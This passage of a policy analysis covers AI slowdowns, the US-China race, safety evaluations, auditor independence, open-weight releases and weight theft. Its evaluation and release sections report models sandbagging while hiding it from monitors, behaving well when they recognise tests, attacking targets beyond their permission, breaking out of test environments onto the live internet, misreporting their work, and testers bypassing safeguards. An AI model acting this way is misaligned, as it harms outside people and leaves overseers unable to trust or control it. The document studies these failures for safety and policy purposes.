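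The model above gives a rough estimate of how much progress speeds up when the company gets its compute back. At that point, its software is *k/N* times better than it would have been at the same capability without the cut. For the tenfold cut, *k/N* is 10/6, so progress resumes at about 1.7 times the speed it would have had with no slowdown, or about 3.3 times if the company also doubled its chips during the slowdown. The speedup then fades because the company has already found the easier ideas.

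The jump when the limit ends is real, but it need not cancel the limit's benefit, especially if the limit ends gradually. The jump grows as chips accumulate, so it is a more serious problem for an international halt lasting years than for an American slowdown lasting months. Moving compute from research to serving customers does not prevent the jump, because a company can switch the same chips back to training.

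#### Would China catch up?

The other objection is that American companies would give up their lead. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, put that lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Amodei argues that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

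Part of China's speed comes from following the US closely. In December 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that China was six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow so closely. American labs have about 16 times as much compute, but distilling American models removes about half the lead this should give them. Chinese developers also save money by waiting for datasets and training environments to get cheaper, and by using methods that American companies have already shown to work. If US companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy.

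These estimates are uncertain in both directions. They date models by public release, but American companies often keep their best models to themselves, so ChinaTalk would add about two months to the US lead. Distillation may also be getting harder. Anthropic now hides its models' full reasoning and uses software to flag attempts at distillation. It says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. But a customer who uses a model for programming can still see the code it writes and the steps it takes, and can train another model on them.

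The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted completely. To close a seven-month gap in that time, China would have to move at about 58% of the normal American speed. If US companies instead slowed down fourfold and both speeds stayed constant, China would catch up after about 21 months, when the US had made only about five months of normal progress. The period that the AI Futures Project considers dangerous contains 18 months of normal progress. A slowdown by the US alone could therefore provide a useful delay but could not cover the whole period at that pace, which is a good reason to save it for the most dangerous part. The November rule on rented chips could lengthen the delay if officials enforce it.

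A larger lead will not necessarily make Americans more willing to slow down. Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the US would need to be and got no clear answer. Many fears about China concern things that would matter little during a slowdown. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the US but lacks the advanced chips to use it on. Qian worries that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the pace.

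China might also slow down. Carlsmith shows that the race need not be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing whatever the other does, though people often describe it as one. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. You then have a reason to rush if the rival is rushing, but if it isn't, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%.

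Whether that is worth it depends on how much you want to win. If your own victory has a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0, rushing alone is worth 0.5, and mutual restraint is worth 0.9 times the value you put on a world in which neither side dominates. Restraint is better if you value that world at more than about 0.56. A government that sees any compromise as nearly worthless, or does not believe in the risk, will still rush. For others, a credible sign that the rival will hold back could be enough to persuade them to do the same, so assuming that China will rush could help cause it to.

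An American lead may not be worth much if other countries can steal the models behind it. The AI Futures Project thinks US companies are far from being able to protect their models from a determined state. If they race to build a dangerous model before they can protect it, China could have a copy almost immediately. A company that slowed its research and put the effort into security might end up further ahead.

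## Safety tests and who runs them

Several proposals for pacing AI research depend on measuring how dangerous a model is, and evaluations are the main way to do that. An evaluation lowers the risk of catastrophe only if its result changes a decision, such as when a company learns that its model could help someone build a weapon and then changes the model or withholds it.

### What a test is worth

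The share of the risk that a test removes is the product of three numbers:

- the chance that the test detects a dangerous model;
- the chance that detection changes what the developer or a government does;
- the share of the harm that the change prevents.

If these are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the test removes 36% of the risk. If some models recognise the test and behave well only during it, the chance of detection might fall by half, to 0.4, and the test would remove 18%. A rule that forced the developer to act on every detection would raise that back to 36%. Making results binding can therefore reduce risk as much as doubling the chance of detection, and it doesn't need a scientific breakthrough.

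A test can also do harm if people relax when a model passes. Suppose the developer monitors its models in use, which by itself leaves 70% of the risk, but stops monitoring any model that passes the test. If the test has a detection rate of 0.8, about 51% of the risk remains, so the test is still worth having. With a rate of 0.4, about 75% remains, which is more than with monitoring alone.

### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

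Capability tests measure what a model can do when it tries. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published the results of a test called Zero Energy, in which a model must take control of part of a fictional research company's simulated network. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A set-up error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The two Astra models clearly have abilities that Sol lacked, but the result doesn't show that they could break into any well-defended company. The UK's National Cyber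 Security Centre told organisations to reconsider their risk assessments, so the test may change decisions even if OpenAI does nothing.

A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have refused to answer. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning line. It scored 90% if refusals count as correct answers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

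Testers may also give a model too little time or help. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. When OpenAI's own experts let Astra work for up to 41 hours with as many as 64 helper agents, it broke into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The two teams may have meant different things by "hardened", but a low score is at best a lower limit on what a model can do.

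A model could also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Astra could hide its sandbagging when OpenAI told it to. On a test of dangerous knowledge, a program that read the models' reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes but nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to hide its sandbagging.

Behaviour tests measure what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company to see whether the models would sabotage safety research. The researchers also studied whether the models could tell the simulation from real use.

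Test environments are hard to disguise. In April 2026 AISI put an AI agent in a closed-off environment on its own research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get dangerous help from a model despite its refusals and filters. By December 2025 AISI had bypassed the safeguards of every system it had tested, but the time its staff needed to find a method that worked on nearly any request had risen from minutes to several hours, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Four private firms tested Astra and found no bypass serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards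 refused 83% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66% for Sol. Astra also refused harmless requests slightly more often than Sol did.

Safeguard tests have the best record of changing what a developer does, probably because the developer can repair a filter without giving up its product. Withholding a model because of a capability test is a much bigger sacrifice. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. CAISI's team combined them with a trick that misled the model and could then take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes this and similar work as leading to quick repairs.

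### When to test

A developer that tests a model during training has the most options, because it can still stop the run, correct the rewards or secure the weights before many people have access to them. When OpenAI determined in August that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety rules, it encrypted the saved copies of the model and paused work that did not meet its new controls. But the model is still changing during training, so a test can miss abilities that the model gains later. The developer also learns little about misuse by customers, because it has not yet finished the safeguards that customers will face.

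OpenAI now also tests a model's behaviour before its staff can use it widely. If the model fails, OpenAI keeps it out of general internal use, and even if it passes, OpenAI restricts its use at first. This is the right moment to look for signs of a loss of control inside the company, because the model is about to get tools, permissions and a part in building its successor. A test at this stage will miss problems that appear only after weeks of work, and it is no better than the earlier one at predicting what customers will do.

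Testers can examine the whole product, including its filters and monitoring, only just before release, so this is the best time to test for misuse. By then, however, the company may have been using the model for months, and someone may have stolen it. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, makes this argument against relying on pre-release tests. It adds that people can change a model after the test. Removing its refusals by fine-tuning, for example, can cost as little as $200.

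Testing at any of the three moments does little to prevent a seizure of power. The people who could seize power may also choose the tests and read the results, and a model that obeys its owners could pass every test.

### What outside testers learned about GPT-6 Astra

Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had three days to test a nearly finished version of Astra and could read the model's reasoning on two of those days. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. This would be a very large improvement if Astra behaved in the test as it does in real use.

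But Astra often recognised that it was in a test. It mentioned this in its reasoning in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning effort setting, and in 50.6% at the highest. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the high setting. These rates count only what the models wrote down, so they may be too low. Apollo said that, because of this recognition and the short time available, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment.

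AISI simulated difficult hacking exercises in which someone seemed to have left the internet connected by accident. Astra sometimes went beyond its permitted targets and attacked simulated outside software projects. It completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). OpenAI's earlier system card gives a lower figure for Astra, 60 in 499, presumably from a different set of runs. When AISI's instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, the number fell to 2 in 500, so clearer instructions seem to be an easy and effective precaution.

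Astra looked more dangerous than Sol on AISI's test, but OpenAI had tested for something similar, and there Astra looked much safer. OpenAI planted a forbidden shortcut in very hard hacking exercises. Without its usual safeguards, Sol made a substantial attempt to exploit the shortcut 55.4% of the time at the highest effort, and Astra never did. Both results can be correct, because each test covers a narrow set of temptations. The disagreement is a good argument for having more than one tester, since OpenAI's test alone would have suggested that the problem had gone away.

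AISI could not tell how much Astra's recognition that it was being tested had affected AISI's own results. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes pointed out real mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that the targets were fake, the test is much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. AISI also ran out of time to test whether Astra could evade monitoring during long tasks with tools, and made no claim about how well people can monitor the model overall.

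Rodriguez (2026), a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, summarised this by saying that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. The second claim is true, but the first fairly describes only what Apollo concluded from its own tests. AISI reported specific bad behaviour, and Irregular measured abilities without judging whether the model was safe. Rodriguez also said that Astra recognised tests about half the time, which is true only at the highest effort setting.

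OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, the same day as its system card. It said it did so because Astra was more likely than Sol to respect restrictions across its alignment tests. It also began monitoring customers' use of Astra with tools for signs that the model was exceeding its instructions. That was a sensible response to unreliable tests, but the monitor does not cover every way of using Astra, and OpenAI concedes that harmful actions can happen before the monitor intervenes. Six days later, OpenAI revised the card to stress that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable.

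Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real work, as OpenAI did in its simulation of internal coding tasks. It restored each task to the point just before the original agent's last turn and let Astra continue. When a judge model was asked to pick the original from a pair, it wrongly chose Astra's version 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of these tasks. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had mentioned it, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. This is better evidence of good behaviour than a staged scenario can provide, but past office work contains few chances to do something catastrophic. Astra may also have recognised some tests without saying so in its written reasoning.

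### Tests that reached real systems

In a hacking test, testers give a capable model a target and often switch off its safeguards to see everything it can do. If the test environment fails to contain the model, it can attack real people's computers. This happened several times in 2026. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had broken out of an internal hacking test. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three organisations' systems during tests, after an outside firm's test environment had wrongly been left connected to the internet.

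Government testers had the same problem. Between 25 and 28 July, agents AISI was testing took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, some directed at real people and organisations, according to a technical paper quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that the actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, most of them with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and some with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent contacted the maintainer of a real software project as part of an attempted attack. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. A private testing firm reported unauthorised activity at about the same time, according to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more 'unsanctioned' model hacks*.

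AISI isn't sure how far Mythos 5 realised that it was dealing with real people. According to OpenAI's system card, other companies' models in earlier incidents wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they broke the rules. A model that often suspects it is being tested can therefore be dangerous in two ways: it may behave well in a test because it thinks someone is watching, and it may attack a real system because it thinks the system is simulated.

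Any estimate of a test's value should include these risks. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a test reduces that chance by 18%, or 0.18 percentage points. If the test itself has a 0.05% chance of causing the same catastrophe, that cancels more than a quarter of the benefit. These figures are invented, and nothing that happened in 2026 came near a catastrophe. But the risk from testing grows with the model's abilities, while the benefit may shrink if models recognize that they are being tested.

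Better isolation is the obvious remedy. AISI announced security changes to its tests on 1 October and said that work remained, and it ran Zero Energy without internet access. The incidents were also somewhat useful as evidence. AISI based its test of Astra on cases in which models had attacked real software projects, and OpenAI designed its planted shortcut after the Hugging Face attack. Either test could miss a kind of failure that nobody has seen before, and AISI calls detecting such failures an urgent and open problem.

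### Government testing under the June 2026 order

Most outside testers work under terms agreed with the developer, though a government could in principle insist on better terms. The newsletter writer Jordamøn (2026) reports in *LLMs on Lockdown* that CAISI, which already had voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models.

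In June President Trump signed an executive order on testing AI models before release, which Zvi describes in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*. The order gave federal agencies two months to design a classified test of hacking ability, which would determine which models the order covers. Agencies also had to set up a voluntary framework under which a company can give the government confidential access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days.

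The order expressly creates no licence, permit or other requirement for government approval. A company can decline to take part, and the order does not allow officials to block a release because of a bad result. In terms of the three numbers, the government may improve detection, but the company still decides whether to release.

Zvi nevertheless calls the scheme mandatory in practice, because a frontier company that refused would expect the government to retaliate. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of government contracting, argues more narrowly that companies will have to take part if they want to do business with the federal government. This pressure may well get companies to submit their models, but it is less reliable for getting anyone to act on the results, because there is no rule for what the company or officials should do after a failed test.

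The policy writer Dean Ball objects that if the thresholds are classified, most of a company's researchers can't know whether the order covers the model they are training. He also doubts that intelligence agencies could make a model any safer in 30 days. Neil Chilson, another policy analyst, notes that the order sets no firm deadline for deciding whether it covers a model, which could let officials favour some companies over others. Thirty days is still ten times as long as Apollo had with Astra. The larger problem is that the order covers only tests of hacking ability before release, which will not show whether a model can help with biological weapons or has been misbehaving inside the company for months.

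### Evaluators inside companies

An evaluator who works inside a company can follow a model from training to release and see how staff use it during that time. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic are the best example so far. Its evaluators learned things they could not have learned from a three-day test of a finished product, but Anthropic decided how much of their evidence the public could see.

Representative Lori Trahan has proposed giving such evaluators legal backing. The federal government would accredit private organisations to work inside frontier companies, assess their safety practices, and call in federal and state enforcers when a company falls short. The evaluators would see more, and their bad findings would go to someone with the power to act on them. This would be most useful before a company starts using a model internally, when outsiders currently see the least.

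Long stays put independence at risk, though. People who share an office with the company's staff and depend on its goodwill for access may become reluctant to embarrass it. They also learn valuable secrets, so the company has a legitimate reason to control what they publish, which it can also use as an excuse to hide bad news.

### Who should choose the auditor

A company that picks and pays its own auditor can pick a lenient one next time. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs" so that the labs will keep working with them, CalMatters reports. Even an auditor that isn't corrupt may agree to a shorter test, choose milder wording, or not insist on seeing the model's reasoning.

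California has two laws on AI auditors, and Governor Gavin Newsom has moved up their effective dates. AB 1405 creates a registry that lets the public see who the auditors are, and SB 813 deals with standards, which can exclude incompetent auditors. Neither law removes the pressure Saurous described if the company still chooses its auditor.

The expert panel that advised Newsom in November therefore proposed two further steps. The state would license auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or technical skill. It would also consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, instead of letting companies hire them. Companies would still pay for the evaluations, but an auditor would no longer lose business by disappointing a company. Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, welcomed the report for advancing the discussion of independent evaluation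 but did not specifically endorse assignment.

Having the state assign auditors has drawbacks too. OpenAI works with the same private testers across several releases, and says that this lets them learn its systems and improve their attacks. If the state rotated auditors often, each would have to learn a company's systems from scratch, and fewer would find the difficult flaws. Officials would also need enough expertise to tell a good auditor from a bad one. As a reasonable compromise, the state could assign an auditor to a company for several releases in a row, with guaranteed minimum time and access, and then assign a new one. The company could still hire its own testers, as long as their results did not count as the independent audit.

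## Release, open weights and theft

After testing a model, the developer has to decide who may use it. It can keep the model to itself, share it with a few organisations, sell access over the internet or publish the weights. Each successive option adds users and reduces the developer's control, and nobody can reverse the publication of weights.

### Four forms of access

| Form of access | Who uses the model | What the developer gives up |
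|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Its own staff and their AI agents | Nothing yet, though theft and misbehaviour are already possible |
| Trusted partners | Organisations it has chosen | Direct supervision of the people using the model |
| Monitored service | Anyone with an account | Knowledge of who most users are and what they want |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with a copy | Monitoring, filters, bans, repairs and withdrawal |

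When a developer gives trusted partners access to a model, it normally keeps the weights and can read the logs, but it relies on the partners to supervise their staff and protect their accounts. A monitored service has far too many users for people to watch, so programs flag suspicious requests. An attacker can split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions, or open a new account after a ban.

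A developer that runs its model as a service can still repair a filter overnight or switch the model off. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Nobody could carry out such an order for a model that people had already downloaded.

A model with three trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up three terabytes and fits on a single hard drive. Each copy works as well as the original without any contact with the developer. If 10,000 people download the model and 99.9% of them delete it when asked, ten copies remain, and their owners can make more. Running a model of that size takes expensive chips, which prevents some people from using it for a while. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for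 a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

### The case for open weights and the case against

People who run a model on their own computers don't have to send their data to its developer. They can adapt the model to their work, and no company can change it or take it away. Some safety research, including part of AISI's, also needs the weights. Commey (2026) adds in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that independent programmers maintain software, and work in languages, that a few chosen companies would never cover.

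Open weights may also keep a few companies from gaining too much power. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that restricting access concentrates power and diverts money from making society more resistant to attack. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) warns that a single AI provider could become too big to fail, which would weaken the government's ability to protect national security. The order of 12 June also gave foreign customers a good reason to want a model that Washington can't switch off.

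Publishing model weights protects less against a seizure of power than it first seems to. Published models can check a powerful group only if they are about as good as the group's own and other people have enough chips to run them. Open models are usually months behind the best closed ones, and a group with most of the chips could run far more copies than everyone else.

The first argument against releasing a model's weights is that people can bypass or remove its safeguards. The Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task when AISI tested it, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. Someone who has the weights can also remove refusals altogether, and no developer can monitor or ban that person.

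Epoch AI reported on 29 October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Open weights also make the last step of a loss of control harder to prevent, because nobody can shut down every copy that strangers are running.

In *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024) thought the ideological conflict between supporters of open and closed models was receding. Few people on either side now defend the same release policy for every model, so the remaining question is how much harm a particular release would add.

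### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what other models and tools already allow. Suppose attackers have a 10% chance of carrying out a very large attack this year with the models they can already get, and a 12% chance if a developer publishes a new one. The marginal risk of publishing is two percentage points, even if attackers would use the new model for any attack.

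Measuring how much risk a release adds is the right way to judge that release, but it can mislead over a series of them. If one release raises the risk from 10% to 12%, the next developer will start from 12%, add two points and also call the increase small. After five such releases, the risk will have doubled from 10% to 20%.

Marginal risk also depends on who the user is. In Commey's model, people without access find a substitute at a constant rate of *λ* per year, for example through theft, distillation or downloading a foreign model. The chance that someone still has no substitute after *t* years is *e^(−λt)*, so an immediate release adds that much to their chance of having access by then. Commey's starting values for *λ* are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After one year, release has added 39 percentage points for the attackers and 50 for the defenders.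 For amateurs with hardly any other way to get access, it has added nearly 100.

These rates are assumptions, and real ones would vary a lot between countries and kinds of model. If the assumed rates are roughly right, withholding a model mainly stops amateurs, and it holds back defenders more than it does a foreign intelligence service. Commey does not conclude that developers should publish, because misuse by amateurs, or the inability to take the weights back, may matter more than the help to defenders. He compared controlled access, a head start for defenders and two kinds of open release, and each came out best under some set of assumptions.

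### How far behind are open models?

Researchers estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding how long ago a closed model was as good as today's best open one. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's capabilities index in April 2026, and Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. An estimate based on a single model is rough, because each score is uncertain. The range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which includes the score of GPT-5.5, a closed model that OpenAI released three days later.

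| Estimate | What the researchers compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |

Much of the disagreement about how far open models trail the frontier comes from the choice of test. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind across five subjects. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it five months behind on 70 short hacking tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a model that was released seven months before it and was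 not at the frontier even then. Open models may therefore be further behind on long tasks than on short ones, but AISI treats the long simulations as weaker evidence because it has few of them.

AISI also found that the gap in hacking ability, which was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, had since narrowed. It warned that this did not show whether open models would match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. Epoch AI's later figure is towards the longer end of AISI's range, so the narrowing may have stopped.

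Delaying the publication of a dangerous model by half a year can reduce risk less than it might seem. If publishing a model adds one percentage point a year to the risk of catastrophe, and someone else will publish its equal in six months, withholding it avoids half a point, or more if people use the time to make the model less dangerous. But this estimate assumes that other developers keep publishing. If the leading developers of open models also withheld their most dangerous ones, the delay could be much longer. A withheld model is also harder for competitors to distil, so the usual lag may underestimate the delay.

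### Three decisions in 2026

#### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said in its announcement, which Willison quotes, that the model had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It expected others to have similar abilities soon and wanted to give the software industry time to prepare. Nolan (2026) reported that the company was concerned about large-scale AI-driven attacks within the year.

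The partners benefited first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco and CrowdStrike among them. There were nearly 50 partners at the start, and Anthropic later invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Many of the billions of people who use these companies' products benefited indirectly. Smaller firms and volunteer programmers outside the programme had to wait.

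Anthropic also benefited, because withholding a model as too dangerous to sell is good publicity. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the announcement to 2019, when OpenAI held back GPT-2 while promoting worries about it. Anthropic's claims had more independent support than OpenAI's, because AISI found that Mythos Preview made one of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen.

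AISI named one other large jump, by GPT-5.5, which OpenAI offered to customers on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. AISI did not say that the two models were equal, but Anthropic's lead over its closest rival was probably short. OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 as a service, so it could still monitor how people used it. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one would match Mythos Preview between August and November. Epoch AI's estimate of 16 October suggests that open models had reached about that level at most by then, so the head start over people using open models was probably around six months.

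Whether six months is enough depends on how fast the partners work. In Commey's model, a head start succeeds only if the chosen defenders finish putting protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders take *1/μ* years on average, attackers find substitutes at the rate *λ*, and the window lasts *τ* years, the chance of success is

*μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))*.

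With Commey's value of 0.95 for *λ* and a six-month window, the chance is 74% if defenders need three months on average and 32% if they need a year. In the second case, even an unlimited window would raise it only to 51%. Helping defenders work faster can therefore do more than making everyone else wait longer.

#### GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities

OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-6 Astra in September. It gave only a small group of testers access to the model's advanced hacking abilities, and sold the model to ordinary customers with safeguards that refuse requests to use them. OpenAI said it did this because Astra had reached the Critical level, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to extend access to more defenders later through its Daybreak Blue programme, according to OpenAI's *Path to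 Astra* (2026).

The testers got the strongest tools, while everyone else got a very capable model for other work. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI considered sales of defensive cybersecurity a critical source of revenue. This gives the company a commercial reason to widen access quickly as well as carefully.

This restriction is weaker than Anthropic's was, because anyone with an account can use a model that has the dangerous abilities, and only the safeguards stop them from using those abilities. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI makes the model more cautious for accounts it considers risky, but the figure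 still shows why refusals need monitoring behind them.

If the same lag of four to seven months applies to Astra, an open-weight model would match it between January and April 2027. OpenAI's restriction could keep people from using these abilities without safeguards until about then, if nobody steals the weights and no rival's closed model offers the same abilities with fewer restrictions.

#### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

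On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had become less inclined to avoid tasks, but it did not meet the company's standard for staying within what users had authorised and telling them what it had done, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. Those faults are more dangerous in a model that people leave unsupervised, and Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that OpenAI had expected Astra to be much better at working without human help.

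Customers who would have given the model access to their files and accounts benefited most. Competitors probably benefited too, since OpenAI had one fewer product to sell. The short wait ended on 18 November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

How soon rivals caught up matters much less here than in the other two cases. If a criminal can already get one model that finds software flaws, a second adds little. But a model that exceeds its instructions harms its users whatever other companies are selling, so nearly all of the risk it poses is additional. The value of the delay depends on whether OpenAI fixed the fault. Zvi's impression that GPT-6.2 Astra was also prone to go beyond its assigned task suggests that OpenAI may not have fixed it completely. A company that shelves a release can also still use the model internally, where the same kind of misbehaviour can do harm.

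### When restrictions push users elsewhere

Restrictions on access also affect which models honest people choose. *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (RAND, 3 September 2026) describes a formal model of that choice. In the model, users choose between governed channels, which society can monitor, and ungoverned ones based on their relative cost, and policies work by changing that cost. A policy can move users into monitored channels as intended, have little effect, or backfire and speed up the uncontrolled spread of AI.

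An example with invented numbers shows how each of these can happen. A hundred organisations want an AI model. A monitored service costs each of them 10 units a month, counting the price, paperwork and delays. Running an open-weight model themselves would cost between 5 and 25 units a month, depending on their staff and equipment, with the organisations spread evenly across that range. The 25 that can do it for less than 10 run their own model, and the other 75 use the service.

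- **The restriction works.** A new rule makes it harder to rent chips anonymously and adds 5 units to the cost of running an open model. That cost now starts at 10, so all 25 have reason to move to the monitored service.
- **It does little.** If running an open model had cost everyone between 1 and 3 units, the same rule would have left it well below 10, and nobody would have moved. Identity checks that added 5 units to both channels would not change the relative cost either.
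- **It backfires.** The government requires lengthy checks on users of the monitored service only, which raises its cost to 15. Now 50 organisations run their own models, twice as many as before.

A restriction therefore needs to make the unmonitored channel harder or more expensive to use relative to the monitored one, and enough users must be close to switching. Making the monitored service easier or cheaper can work just as well. OpenAI admitted that Astra's safeguards would at first create more friction than it ultimately wanted, including for people defending their own systems. A security team may switch to GLM-5.3 if the safeguards keep interrupting its work. Approving such teams quickly would help safety as well as sales.

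Unlike honest users, attackers will pay a lot to avoid monitoring. But they benefit when honest users choose unmonitored models, because that spending funds better hosting and tools that attackers can also use. If a rule pushes organisations towards unmonitored models, the effect may outlast the rule, since an organisation that has learned to run its own model has less reason to return to a monitored one.

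Even a well-designed restriction loses its effect as costs fall. If running an open model became 3 units cheaper each year, the 5 units added by the first rule would be offset after 20 months. RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* reaches a similar conclusion about export controls and cloud rules, which it says gain only limited time. As costs fall, the number of people who want a dangerous ability and can afford it keeps growing, until enforcement becomes too expensive. RAND recommends choosing enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly with that number, and using the time gained to build defences at later steps on the route to harm.

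### Protecting the weights from theft

Withholding a model does not delay someone who steals it. Theft can be worse than publication, because the thief gets the model without safeguards while most defenders have no access to it. The public may not know for months that a stolen copy exists.

In Commey's model, the total rate at which an attacker can obtain a substitute is the sum of the rates for each route. If a comparable open-weight model takes six months to appear on average (a rate of 2 per year) and theft takes two years on average (0.5 per year), an attacker who can use either route will wait 4.8 months on average. If poor security cuts the average time for theft to six months, the average wait falls to three months, half of what it would be without theft.

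OpenAI says it protects Astra with encrypted saved copies, stricter isolation of its systems and monitoring of everything the model does internally. Encryption makes a copied file useless without the key. But chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model, so a thief can attack the running system or the people who control the keys. The file's size is another defence. Copying three terabytes takes less than seven hours over a connection of one gigabit per second, but about four weeks if the data centre limits outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, which leaves much more time to notice the theft. Such a low limit is practical for a research cluster but hardly for a service with millions of customers. Wider access also usually means storing copies in more data centres.

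A model that is good at hacking can itself break into other computer systems or escape from the ones it runs on. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped its frontier models in research clusters from running code or using tools with internet access, and then decided case by case which work could safely resume. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company in a close race will be tempted to skip such standards, especially as customers can't tell whether it follows them.

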